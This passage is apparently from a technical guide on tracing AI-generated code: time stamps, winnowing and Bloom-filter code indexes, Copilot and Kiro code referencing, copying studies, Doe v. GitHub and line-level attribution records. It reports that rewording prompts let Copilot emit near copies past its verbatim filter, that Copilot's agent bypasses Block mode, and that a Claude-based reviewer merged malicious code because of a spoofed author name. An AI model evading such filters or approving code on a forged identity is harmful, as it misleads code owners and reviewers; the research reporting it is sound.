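Suppose she does this in 2027 and RSA fails in 2029. In 2031, the new stamp shows that the whole bundle existed in 2027, when nobody could forge the RSA signatures inside it. The first time stamp is therefore genuine, and the court can rely on its 2026 date. She can repeat the process before the second stamp's method weakens. To guard against a sudden failure, she could get one stamp based on ML-DSA and another based on SLH-DSA, following CIRG's advice to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

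An archive can cover 80 million bundles with one new time stamp by putting them into a Merkle tree and stamping the root, as long as it keeps the inclusion proof for every bundle. The timing of the stamp matters more than the number of bundles. If the archive waits until after RSA has failed, say in 2030, the stamp will prove only that the bundles existed in 2030, when a forger could have made them.

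Hash functions also weaken over time. SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but by 2017 researchers could produce two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. If SHA-256 weakens in the same way, time-stamping the old hashes again won't be enough, because a dishonest signer might have prepared two reports with the same hash. The accountant would have to hash the original PDF again with a newer function, so she needs to keep the file as well as its hash.

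## Checking generated code against an index of public code

A time stamp can prove that the agent's script existed in 2026, but not that the script was original. For that, somebody has to compare it with published code, and a coding assistant can do this automatically, before a programmer even sees the suggestion. A typical check has five steps:

1. Normalise the suggestion by removing differences that don't matter, such as spaces and line breaks.
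2. Hash short, overlapping pieces of it and keep some of the hashes as fingerprints.
3. Look up the fingerprints in a public code index, a searchable store of fingerprints made from published source code in the same way.
4. Where fingerprints match, compare the two passages to see how much they share.
5. Block the suggestion, or show it along with the matching files and their licences.

Hashing short pieces of the script lets a copied function match even when the code around it is different, whereas a single hash of the whole script would match only an exact copy.

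### Fingerprinting by winnowing

The simplest way to fingerprint a file is to hash every run of k characters. A 1,500-character script contains 1,451 runs of 50 characters, so an index that kept every hash would be larger than the code itself. The difficulty is choosing which hashes to keep. Keeping every fiftieth hash fails if someone adds a character at the top of a file, because that shifts all the later positions.

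Another option is to keep only the hashes that are divisible by 50. The choice of hashes then no longer depends on their position, but there is no limit on the gaps between fingerprints. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), tried this on 500,000 web pages and found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters with no fingerprints, so the method could not have detected a passage copied from inside it.

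Their own method, winnowing, slides a window along the list of hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, it keeps the one further right. Here is an example with invented hashes and a window of four:

| | Hashes in order | Fingerprints kept |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's script | 41, 23, 67, 12, 58, 35, 90, 46 | 12, 35 |
| Public file | 88, 23, 67, 12, 58, 19, 74, 31 | 12, 19 |

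The script and the public file share the hashes 23, 67, 12 and 58, which fill one window. Winnowing chooses which hash to keep based only on what is in the window, so it keeps the same one in both files, wherever the shared passage occurs. A window of w hashes spans w + k − 1 characters, because the first hash covers k characters and each later one adds one more. Winnowing therefore catches every shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters. It ignores runs shorter than k and may miss those in between.

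With k = 50 and w = 101, the guarantee covers runs of 150 characters. Two neighbouring windows together contain 102 hashes, because moving the window along by one drops the hash at one end and adds one at the other. The window's smallest hash changes only if the smallest of all 102 is at one of those two ends, which happens with probability 2/102, or about 2%. Winnowing would therefore reduce the script's 1,451 hashes to about 28 fingerprints. Schleimer and colleagues tested almost the same setting, with k = 50 and w = 100. Winnowing kept 1.99% of the 1.94 billion hashes from the web pages, compared with a predicted 1.98%.

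Guaranteeing that shorter matches are caught takes more storage. To catch every shared run of 100 characters with the same k, the window has to shrink to 51 hashes, which raises the share of hashes kept to 3.8%. Lowering k instead would produce more coincidental matches, because short runs include the stock phrases of a programming language. Winnowing might be improved a little, but Schleimer and colleagues proved that any method that selects hashes using only the contents of each window must keep at least 1.5/(w + 1) of them, or three-quarters of what winnowing keeps.

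Repetitive data requires a small change to the selection rule. In a long table of zeros, every hash is the same, so taking the rightmost one in each window would keep nearly all of them. The corrected rule reuses the previous window's hash whenever possible, so it keeps only about one per window length.

Winnowing is the basis of MOSS, a service that many universities use to compare students' programs. These settings illustrate the technique and are not a design that GitHub has disclosed. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, also checks about 150 characters of code, but it may find matches in a completely different way.

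### Bloom filters and suffix arrays

A fingerprint table stores each hash with the file it came from. If the software only needs to check whether a fingerprint occurs anywhere, a Bloom filter needs much less space. The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To add a fingerprint, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1.

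Suppose there are two functions, and the fingerprint 12 sets bits 3 and 9. The software later looks up the fingerprint 35, which gives positions 3 and 7. If bit 7 is still 0, nobody has added 35. If other fingerprints have happened to set both bits, the filter reports a match that doesn't exist. For n fingerprints, m bits and h functions, the chance of such a false match is about

(1 − e^(−hn/m))^h

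With ten bits per fingerprint and seven functions, it is 0.8%. The filter never misses a fingerprint that someone has added.

At the 2% rate above, 100 billion characters of public code would produce about 2 billion fingerprints. A Bloom filter could hold them in 2.5 GB, compared with 32 GB for a table that uses eight bytes for each hash and eight for the file's location. But the filter doesn't record which file each fingerprint came from, so a provider using it alone could block matches but not list their sources. Removing one repository (a project's folder of code and its history) also means rebuilding the filter, because other fingerprints may depend on the same bits. A provider could use the filter to dismiss most suggestions and the table to look up the rest.

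A suffix array indexes the whole text and can find exact matches of any length. It lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For the eight words "for item in list for row in table", the sorted positions are 1, 5, 3, 7, 2, 4, 6 and 8, beginning with the two places where "for" occurs. To find "in table", the software looks at the middle of the list, decides which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the process on that half. Doubling the text adds one step, so searching a trillion words takes about 40 steps.

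The sorted order also helps when the whole phrase isn't there. The phrase "in list of names" would fall between "in list for row in table" and "in table". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours, and here it is "in list". A single search therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point.

A suffix array takes a lot of storage because it needs the full text and an entry for every position in it, about fifty times as many entries as winnowing keeps when it selects 2% of positions. The entries for new files would be scattered throughout the sorted list, so building a separate array for them is usually easier than updating the old one.

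Winnowing can also slow down as the index grows, because common fingerprints point to more files. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) built a MOSS-style search and found that the time per query rose almost in proportion to the number of files. To avoid this, they added a first stage in which a small model turns each piece of code into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that a fragment and the file it came from have similar lists. The software finds the 100 files with the closest lists and uses winnowing only to rank those. In a test with 100,000 pieces of code, this ranked the true source higher on average than winnowing alone for fragments of 60 tokens, or about six lines, but did worse for fragments of seven tokens.

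### GitHub Copilot's code referencing

Copilot has had a filter for suggestions that match public code since June 2022. At first it could only block them. According to GitHub's *Preview*, the filter applied to suggestions of at least 150 characters and ignored spaces and line breaks. GitHub later added code referencing, which shows where the matching code appears.

GitHub says Copilot compares each suggestion and "the surrounding code of about 150 characters" with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. Elsewhere, GitHub describes 150 characters as the minimum length of a matching suggestion. Either way, a short idiom should rarely produce a match by itself. For example, thousands of JavaScript files use the same 65-character line to start a program built with the React library, but some of the code around that line would also have to match.

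The index covers billions of files, and each check must finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds to avoid noticeably delaying the suggestion. GitHub reports matches in less than 1% of suggestions. Copilot adapts its suggestions to the code around them, so matches are very rare in an existing program and much more common in an empty or nearly empty file. A forty-line script that starts from a blank file, like the retailer's, is therefore more likely than average to contain a match. Even at a match rate of 0.5%, a programmer who sees 200 suggestions a day would get about one match daily.

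If the programmer allows matching code and accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot adds an entry to a log in the code editor. GitHub gives an example for the editor Visual Studio Code, using FizzBuzz, a common beginner's exercise. The entry contains:

- the date and time when the programmer accepted the suggestion;
- the file, line and column where it went in;
- an extract of the suggested code;
- the web address of each matching file, with its licence if Copilot found one.

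The example has two matches, one under the permissive MIT licence and one marked "unknown". Each address includes the identifier of a particular version of the repository, so a reader can see the file as it was then, even if its owner has since edited it. The entry stays in the programmer's log and isn't included with the script, so the accountant would have to ask the retailer for it.

The alternative to referencing is Block mode, which hides any suggestion that is a match "or a near match". GitHub does not define a near match. Individual users can choose the setting, but an organisation's setting overrides theirs. Blocking means the programmer doesn't have to judge each match, but it can also keep them from finding out that a well-maintained library already does the job. In 2024, Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilots Obtuse Responsible AI Refusal* described complaints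 about continual messages that Copilot had blocked a response because it matched public code.

Referencing gives the programmer more information, but often doesn't identify a single source. GitHub found that matching code frequently appears in dozens or even hundreds of repositories, sometimes under conflicting licences. A long list of matches is good evidence that the code is common, but it doesn't reliably show who wrote it first.

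### What the check leaves out

Copilot's index contains only code from public GitHub repositories. If the script resembles an example in a textbook, on another hosting site or in a competitor's private repository, the check will find nothing unless that code is also in a public GitHub repository.

For suggestions in the editor, Copilot also doesn't check code the programmer wrote or suggestions the programmer has altered. If someone accepts ten lines, changes two and pastes in another twenty from a website, the log will cover only part of the result. A log with no matches therefore doesn't show that the finished file has none. A company that wants to check the whole file has to scan it separately, and GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat recommends intellectual property scanning for this reason.

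GitHub refreshes the index every few months. Suppose it built the current one on 1 September, and the agent wrote its script on 1 December. The index would not contain a file published in October. That may matter little if the model finished its training before October, although an agent with web access could have read the file while working. Deletions are more worrying, because the model may have learned years ago from a repository that its owner deleted in August, and the index would not contain it. The index can also return dead links to files that owners have moved or deleted since September.

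### Chat answers and autonomous agents

In Copilot Chat, the notice comes with the answer, so the programmer can read it before using the code. In Visual Studio Code, a line at the end of the answer gives the number of licence types among the matches and links to the matching code, the licences and the addresses. On GitHub's website, the notice gives the number of repositories instead. GitHub's list of places that show references doesn't include Eclipse, the mobile app or Windows Terminal, although Copilot Chat runs in all three.

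Copilot also has a cloud agent that writes and changes code without a programmer approving each line. It has supported referencing since February 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). The agent's session log highlights matching code and links to the original. The agent does not support Block mode, so if an organisation has chosen Block, the agent still uses the matching code and records the match in the log.

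This weakens the protection where people are least likely to be watching. With Block turned on, a programmer using Copilot in an editor never sees a matching suggestion, but the same organisation's agent could put that suggestion into a program, and nobody would know unless they opened the session log. The log is easy to find because, since March 2026, each of the agent's commits (saved sets of changes in a repository) has carried a permanent link to it (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). An organisation that relies on Block would need to require someone to check these logs for matches before accepting the agent's work.

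An agent built directly on a model's API, as the retailer's may well be, has no such check unless its developer adds one. GitHub offers its matching service to other developers through Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, so the retailer could use it to check the script without switching to Copilot.

### Amazon's reference tracker

Amazon is moving customers from Amazon Q Developer to a newer coding assistant with different default settings. Amazon Q Developer has references on by default in most code editors, according to AWS's *Using code references*. Its log in Visual Studio lists the location of each accepted suggestion, the licence, the referenced source code and the fragment that matched it. When someone turns references off, Amazon Q withholds matching suggestions. It also withholds them in the editor for Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, because that editor can't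 display references.

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* says the company stopped accepting new sign-ups for the editor plugins on 15 May 2026 and will end support for them on 30 April 2027. Their replacement is Kiro, an editor and command-line tool built around agents. Kiro's *Code references*, updated in August 2026, says references are off by default. To turn them on, a programmer ticks a box labelled "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", and can then read the matches in a log called code-references. In a company, the administrator controls the setting and employees can't override it.

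The label suggests that Kiro withholds matching code when the box is unticked, as Amazon Q does. Kiro's description of the administrator's setting supports this, since it refers to opting out of suggestions with references. But on that page Kiro doesn't explicitly confirm this for individual users, and "disabled" could mean only that Kiro stops reporting matches. A company that depends on the difference should test it, for example by asking for a very common function with the setting on and then off.

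| Tool | With references on | With references off or Block on |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in an editor | Log entry after the programmer accepts | Suggestion hidden |
| Copilot's cloud agent | Match highlighted in the session log | The same |
| Amazon Q Developer | Entry in the reference log | Suggestion withheld |
| Kiro (off by default) | Entry in the code-references log | Suggestion probably withheld |

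Amazon discloses less than GitHub about how its check works. Neither of its two guides gives the minimum length of a match, the size of the index or the share of suggestions that match. Both describe a reference as information about the source that the assistant "used to generate a recommendation". This claim goes further than the evidence, because the model may not have learned the code from the similar public file.

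### OLMoTrace and a model's own training data

To find out whether a model could have learned a passage from a particular file, one has to search its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all the data it trains them on. For the largest of these models at the time, that was 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace works on a finished answer:

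1. Starting from each token of the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data.
2. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones, and keeps those that are long and made of uncommon tokens. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents by how well they fit the question and the answer.

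The first step uses a suffix array and the neighbour trick described above, with one search for each starting point. Each search takes about 40 steps, with two disk reads per step, in each of the array's 12 parts, so each token needs about 960 reads. The disks can do 80,000 reads a second, so 100 tokens take about 1.2 seconds. OLMoTrace was tested on one machine with 40 terabytes of fast disks and no graphics chips. Over 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, it took 4.46 seconds on average. That is quick enough for someone reading an answer, but more than 200 times as long as the time Copilot allows for a suggestion.

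OLMoTrace is better suited to prose than to code. A matching run can't continue past a full stop or a line break, so a copied function of forty lines would be split into forty or more pieces. Python also uses full stops inside ordinary commands, which can make the pieces even shorter. For a 458-token answer, the second step keeps only 23 runs, so it would discard many of these pieces. A public code index that ignores line breaks would treat the same function as one long match. Exact search also fails when someone renames the variables.

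The two kinds of search can disagree because they cover different collections:

| Where the matching file was | Public code index | Search of training data |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data, and still public on GitHub | Can find it | Can find it |
| In the training data, but deleted from GitHub before the index was built | May miss it | Can find it |
| In the training data, from another website | Misses it | Can find it |
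| On GitHub, but published after training ended | Can find it after a refresh | Cannot find it |

A match in the training data shows that the model had the chance to learn the passage, but not that it learned it from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an answer. When GPT-4o graded the top-ranked documents, it judged only 63% of them relevant to the question and answer.

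The accountant could use OLMoTrace only if the retailer's agent ran on an OLMo model. Other companies could run the same kind of search on their own training data and offer it to customers without publishing the whole collection, but the results would expose passages from the data, including any copyrighted or personal material. Gurioli and colleagues want developers to publish their training data, or at least an index that others can search. The EU's AI Act requires only a public summary of the data, which doesn't help to trace a forty-line script.

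Some open code collections already contain the information such a search would need. The Stack v2, which developers used to train the code model StarCoder2, comes from the public archive Software Heritage. Each file has a repository name, any licences that a scanner detected, and a permanent identifier that links to its history in the archive. A match could therefore lead to the people who committed the code, even if the repository is no longer on GitHub.

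## Deciding what a code match means

Suppose Copilot wrote the retailer's script and its log lists a public file that shares part of it. A programmer at the retailer has to decide what to do about the match. She could take the following questions in order, since an early answer often settles the matter:

1. Is the shared code distinctive, or would many programmers write it the same way?
2. Is the matching file the original, or did its owner copy the code from somewhere else?
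3. Which licence governs the original?
4. Did the model learn the code from that file or from a copy of it?
5. Should the retailer keep the code, add a notice, use the library it came from, or replace it?

### FizzBuzz

In the FizzBuzz exercise, programmers print the numbers from 1 to 100, replacing multiples of three with "Fizz", multiples of five with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". The usual Python solution has nine lines. Suppose programmers have four real choices when writing it, such as the name of the variable, each with two equally common options. One in 16 people who solve the exercise independently will then write exactly the same code as the solution in any given repository. A model is even more likely to match existing code, because it favours the most common option at each step.

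The log might list dozens of repositories, some under the permissive MIT licence, some under the stricter GPL and some with no licence. The programmer doesn't need to choose between them or find out who wrote FizzBuzz first. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, and US courts give little or no protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Putting nine standard lines under the GPL doesn't give anyone control over the same lines in other people's code. She can keep the code without a notice, unless the match also includes something unusual, such as a long joke in a comment.

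### A forty-line function under the GPL

Now suppose the match is a forty-line function that estimates return rates from incomplete sales records. It has an unexplained cut-off of 0.37 and a spelling mistake in a comment, and the log lists only one repository, under version 3 of the GPL. If the function involved forty two-way choices, the chance of an independent match would be about one in a trillion. Real choices depend on one another, so this is only a rough guide, but the spelling mistake is hard to explain by chance. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes shared errors among the signs of copying that courts consider.

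The repository may still not be the source, because its owner could have copied the function from a project that is now private or deleted. The programmer can check when the function first appeared in the repository, although commit dates are easy to fake. They can also search for its most unusual line on other sites and in the Software Heritage archive.

She should also read the file's header, because the file's licence may differ from the repository's. StarCoder's developers excluded repositories with restrictive licences from its training data, but Xu and colleagues found that some copyleft code remained, often because of this mismatch.

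The GPL is a copyleft licence, so anyone who distributes the code, or a program based on it, must do so under the same licence. Using the function inside the company doesn't trigger this duty, but sending the script to an outside accountant probably does. The script is already source code, so the retailer has nothing more to disclose, but it would need to add the copyright notice and the licence text, and let the accountant share and change the script on the same terms. That is a small burden for a one-off analysis. A software company with the same function in a commercial product might have to release the product's source code, so it would probably prefer to replace the function or buy a separate licence from the author.

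The safer way to replace the function is to have someone who hasn't seen it write a new one from a description of what it should do. Renaming the variables doesn't count as replacing it. If the function belongs to a maintained library, the retailer could use the library instead. This keeps the notices in place and makes it easier to get bug fixes, but the GPL still applies.

### When similar code isn't copied

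Xu and colleagues used WizardCoder, a model with public training data, to find out how similar code can be without copying. They took 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 that the model had almost certainly not been trained on. They gave the model the start of each file and the function's name and description, then had it generate the rest.

Its code was generally closer to the original when the function came from the training data. But some of the unseen functions also had very high similarity scores, occasionally a perfect 1. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that the model copied anything. Xu and colleagues looked for a stricter standard and settled on four conditions:

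- The original function has more than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, which is one more than the number of branches and loops, is above 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6.
- The two versions share at least one identical comment.

Twenty-four of the model's functions met this standard, and all 24 originals were in the training data. In a second round with new functions and an additional model, 33 more met it, and their originals were all in the training data too. Five developers and three software lawyers then compared these 33 pairs without knowing where they came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation in 32. The nine-line FizzBuzz has a complexity of 5 but is too short to qualify, while the forty-line function would probably qualify.

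The two rounds produced 30,000 functions from unseen originals with no false alarms, which suggests a false positive rate below about 0.01%. But Xu and colleagues had removed every unseen function that resembled something in the training data, so the test left out the popular patterns most likely to match by coincidence. A match that meets the standard is good evidence that the model learned some copy of the function, but weaker evidence that it learned from the particular file in the log. The standard also misses copied functions that are short or have no comments.

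### Measured rates of copying

Xu and colleagues then tested 14 models on 4,187 functions from widely reused files. The median function's file appeared in 54 projects. Whenever a model's code met the standard, they asked the model which licence applied. These are the results for the nine models with at least 20 such cases:

| Model | Strikingly similar functions | Correct licence given | Correct for copyleft code |
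|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 73% | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 69% | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 74% | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 59% | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 (0.69%) | 72% | 0 of 3 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 27 (0.64%) | 4% | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 (0.60%) | 72% | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% | No cases |

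The percentages are not rates for everyday use, because the models are now more than two years old and the test made copying likely by giving them the openings of popular files. The licence results are still a good reason to look up the licence rather than ask the model.

Copyleft functions made up 27% of the test but only 6% of the strikingly similar results (25 of 435). Developers may have left much copyleft code out of their training data. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies also filter answers to avoid admitting that code came from a copyleft source, but 25 cases are too few to tell.

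*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) describes a similar test of ChatGPT on about 6,900 copyleft methods (functions that belong to a class). The average similarity of ChatGPT's answers to the original was above 0.7 for 1.48% of methods, and at least one answer scored above 0.7 for 3.35%. This standard is looser than LiCoEval's, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable. ChatGPT was more likely to produce close copies when it was given more of the original code around the method, whereas Copilot's matches are rarer when the surrounding code is the customer's own.

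Both tests covered single functions. An agent can write a whole program and copy code from a website while it works, so these rates are a poor guide to what agents do in 2026. If the retailer's agent had web access, its session log may be a more direct way to find the code's source than any similarity score.

### Near copies that pass a filter

A log with no matches wouldn't have proved the script original either. The index has gaps, and a filter can also miss code that differs slightly from an indexed file. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested Copilot's filter on a famous function from the video game Quake that quickly estimates an inverse square root. The filter blocked the function when Copilot was given the original opening. When the opening used a different naming style, Copilot wrote the same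 algorithm in that style and the filter let it through.

Ippolito and colleagues also built a stricter filter. Before adding a token, the software checked whether it would complete a run of ten tokens that occurred in the training data, and if so, it chose another token. A 1.6 GB Bloom filter was enough to cover the repeated runs in 800 GB of text. Models with this filter still produced near copies, with a synonym, a misspelling or changed punctuation wherever the exact text was blocked. In a separate test without the filter, including near copies raised the count of memorised passages, at most doubling it. The researchers caution that their threshold for a near copy may include too many passages or too few.

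GitHub now says Block mode also covers near matches, so the 2022 experiment doesn't show how well today's filter works. But no filter can completely avoid the tradeoff, because a looser definition of a match catches more renamed copies but also blocks more independently written code.

### Overlap and influence

Overlap is a relation between two texts, which anyone with both can measure. Influence is a question about cause: would the model have been less likely to write the function if the public file had not been in its training data? One way to define the influence of a file f on an output y is

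log P(y | trained with f) − log P(y | trained without f)

A file can influence the model's output without overlapping with it, as a tutorial that explains the method in words might. A file that does overlap can have almost no influence if the training data contains many copies of the same code. Suppose it contains 54 identical copies of a function. Removing one leaves 53, so the model will probably be about as likely to write the function as before, and each copy's influence is near zero. Removing all 54 might make the function very unlikely. Even when the model clearly copied the function, there may be no good answer to which of the 54 files it copied.

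Training a large model again without each file would cost far too much, so attribution methods estimate the difference. The best known, influence functions, uses gradients, which describe how training on a text would shift the model's weights. In simplified form, the score is

g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(f)

where g(y) and g(f) are the gradients for the output and the file, and H describes how sensitive the model's errors are to changes in each combination of weights. The score is high if training on the file would shift the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely.

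In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but searched only part of the training data. In 2024, Chang and colleagues at Google searched all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data. The OLMo data described earlier is nearly 30 times as big. Chang and colleagues also found that keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer. An attribution score could help a company investigate a disputed function, but it is an estimate, and only someone with the model's weights and training data can compute it.

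### *Doe v. GitHub*

Most open-source licences require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence with it. If a model reproduces the code without them, the user may be infringing the copyright or breaking the licence. Separately, the company behind the model may have broken section 1202(b) of the US Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. This section prohibits intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as names, notices and licence terms, if the person knows or has reason to know that doing so will enable or conceal infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a class action over many outputs could be very expensive.

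Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the notices. The trial judge, Jon Tigar, ruled in 2024 that the section applied only to identical copies, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* reports that he noted the programmers had not found a "single example" of an identical copy. Under this identicality requirement, changing a single variable name might defeat a claim.

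The programmers appealed, and lost on 16 September 2026. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that they had shown enough risk of harm to sue, but that by their own account Copilot creates new works that never had notices rather than removing notices from existing copies. The decision therefore depends on whether anyone removed a notice, not just on how similar the code is. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology industry group that supported GitHub, says that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal.

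Both sides had outside support. STM, an association of academic publishers, joined authors' and news groups in arguing that an identicality requirement contradicts the section's wording and purpose, and international treaties. In *Beyond Infringement*, a student note in the *Stanford Law Review*, Bersh (2026) reads the section as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its notices too. CCIA replies that the section has never required anyone to add notices to a new work just because it resembles an old one, and that such a duty could lead to a lawsuit over every similar output. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) welcomed the ruling for protecting a narrow law from being expanded into a new source of liability.

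The words "remove or alter" fit the companies' reading better. The publishers' stronger argument is about the law's purpose. Someone who receives the forty-line function without its notice lacks the same information whether a person deleted the notice or a model never produced it. If the law should cover both cases, Congress is better placed than a court to change it.

The case isn't over. Two claims for breach of contract remain before the trial court, and the ordinary deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the appeal is 15 December. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider the programmers' "input" theory, that the companies removed notices from the code used for training, because the programmers had forfeited it. Another plaintiff could still raise it. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that, a day after the ruling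 came out, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who are suing over song lyrics.

None of this releases the retailer from the GPL. The appeal concerned only whether the makers of a coding tool had violated section 1202(b), and the function's author could still sue the retailer for ordinary infringement.

### Indemnities and the filter

Some vendors promise to defend business customers against such lawsuits and pay the damages. These indemnities often require customers to use the filter. Microsoft's promise, announced in September 2023, covered only customers who used the guardrails and filters built into its products. For Copilot, GitHub's terms at the time required customers to set the public code filter to Block, and did not cover suggestions the customer had changed. OpenAI's terms from late 2023 excluded customers who had disabled or ignored its filtering or citation features, or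 who should have known the output was infringing.

Vendors revise these terms often, so the retailer should read the version in its own contract. If those terms still require Block, the retailer should ask in writing whether they cover Copilot's cloud agent, which doesn't support that setting. Code referencing also carries a risk under terms like OpenAI's. Once a forty-line match with a GPL file is in the log, the retailer will have difficulty arguing that it couldn't have known, so it should record what it decided about each distinctive match and why.

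## Recording which agent wrote which lines of code

Suppose the retailer decides to replace the function that matched the GPL file. A programmer there first has to work out which lines the agent wrote and which a colleague added afterwards. Like most software teams, the retailer keeps its code in Git, a version control system that stores a project's history as a series of commits. When the programmer committed the agent's forty-line script, Git stored the following:

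| Part of the commit | In this example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A hash that covers every file in the project | Git calculates it |
| Parent | The ID of the previous commit | Git looks it up |
| Author and committer | The programmer's name and email address, twice, with dates | Settings on her computer |
| Message | "Add returns analysis", then "Co-authored-by: Returns Agent" | Whoever makes the commit, or their software |
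| Signature (optional) | None | A private key |

Git hashes all these parts together to get the commit's ID. Each commit contains its parent's ID, so the history forms a hash chain, and changing an old line or message changes every later ID. The chain also protects the recorded author's name, whether or not that name is correct.

### Trailers in the commit message

The last line of the commit message is a trailer, which is a label followed by a value. PeskyPotato (2026) points out in *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits* that Git supported trailers long before people used them for AI, and that software can easily extract them. Some coding agents add one automatically. But a trailer is only text, so anyone can credit an agent that never worked on the code, or delete the line before committing.

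Git doesn't check the author's name. In April 2026, researchers at Manifold Security committed malicious code under the name of a well-known figure in the industry. An automated reviewer running on Claude recognised the name, then approved and merged the code.

Even an accurate trailer applies to the whole commit. If the programmer rewrote three of the agent's forty lines before committing, the trailer doesn't show which three.

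### Line-level records

*Agent Trace* (2026), from the company behind the popular AI code editor Cursor, is a draft standard for recording which lines of code AI wrote. Each record lists the files an AI tool changed and the range of lines that came from each conversation. It labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can include the model's name, a link to the conversation and the commit's ID.

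Suppose the record for the script labels lines 1 to 40 as AI. The programmer later adds five lines of comments at the top and renames a variable on line 20, which is now line 25. To find out who wrote what is now line 35, she can follow Cursor's procedure:

1. Use Git's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed the line. It was the first one, when this was line 30.
2. Look up the record for that commit and file.
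3. Find the range that contains line 30. It is the agent's.

For line 25, the same procedure leads to the programmer's own commit, even though the agent wrote everything on that line except the variable name. Running a formatting tool over the file could cause the same misattribution on all forty lines.

A record can also include a hash of each range, so that software can recognise a block of code that someone has moved but not otherwise changed. Cursor's example uses a 32-bit hash from MurmurHash3, a function designed for speed. That is enough to find moved code but not to prove that nobody has tampered with it. The format has no field for a signature, so anyone who can edit the records can change "ai" to "human". The open-source tool agentdiff signs its records to prevent this.

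The standard is at an early stage. A valid record doesn't have to identify the commit, the model or the conversation, and without the commit, the line numbers may soon be useless. Cursor's example records fail its own schema, which accepts version numbers like "1.0" but not the "0.1.0" they use. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the supporters. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks rated the standard "Assess" in its own *Agent Trace* (2026), after seeing early interest from teams that want to trace AI changes.

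Cursor leaves storage to each tool. Its sample code adds one record per edit to a separate file, according to Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu*. Cursor also doesn't specify what should happen when someone rewrites the commit history. Rebasing replays commits on top of a newer version of the project and gives them new IDs, so a record with the old ID no longer matches the right commit. Jujutsu, a version control system, avoids this with change IDs that stay the same after a rebase. For Git, agentdiff gives each record its own permanent ID and treats the commit's ID as extra information. The record survives a rebase, but the software still has to match it to the new commit.

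### Commits signed for an agent

If the programmer signs the commit with her own key, anyone can confirm that her key signed exactly these files and this message. The signature also covers the trailer, but doesn't prove that the trailer is accurate. The retailer could instead create a separate key for the agent and have the agent's software sign its own commits. Someone checking a commit can then compare its signer with the agent named in the trailer and investigate if they differ.

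A signature from the agent's key shows that something with access to that key made the commit. It doesn't show that the agent wrote every line, because a programmer could have put their own code in the agent's folder beforehand. The agent's key needs the same protection as any other signing key.

The signing software also needs a reliable way to identify which agent is running. If it relies on the most recently changed session file, it can mix up two agents working at the same time. A session ID supplied by the agent's own software is safer.

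A signature is valid for only one exact commit, so rebasing a commit discards its signature, as does squashing several commits into one. The person who rewrites the history can sign the result, but normally not with the agent's key. A hosting site that squashes commits on its own servers doesn't have that key either. The retailer's history would be clearest if the agent signed a commit containing its forty lines, the programmer committed her changes separately, and the project kept both commits.

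### From source code to a released program

If the retailer turns the script into a program for its shops, the people who install it will receive a package without the Git history. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, links the package to that history. The build platform, which turns source code into the package, makes a statement containing the package's hash, the source repository and commit, the build instructions and the platform's identity.

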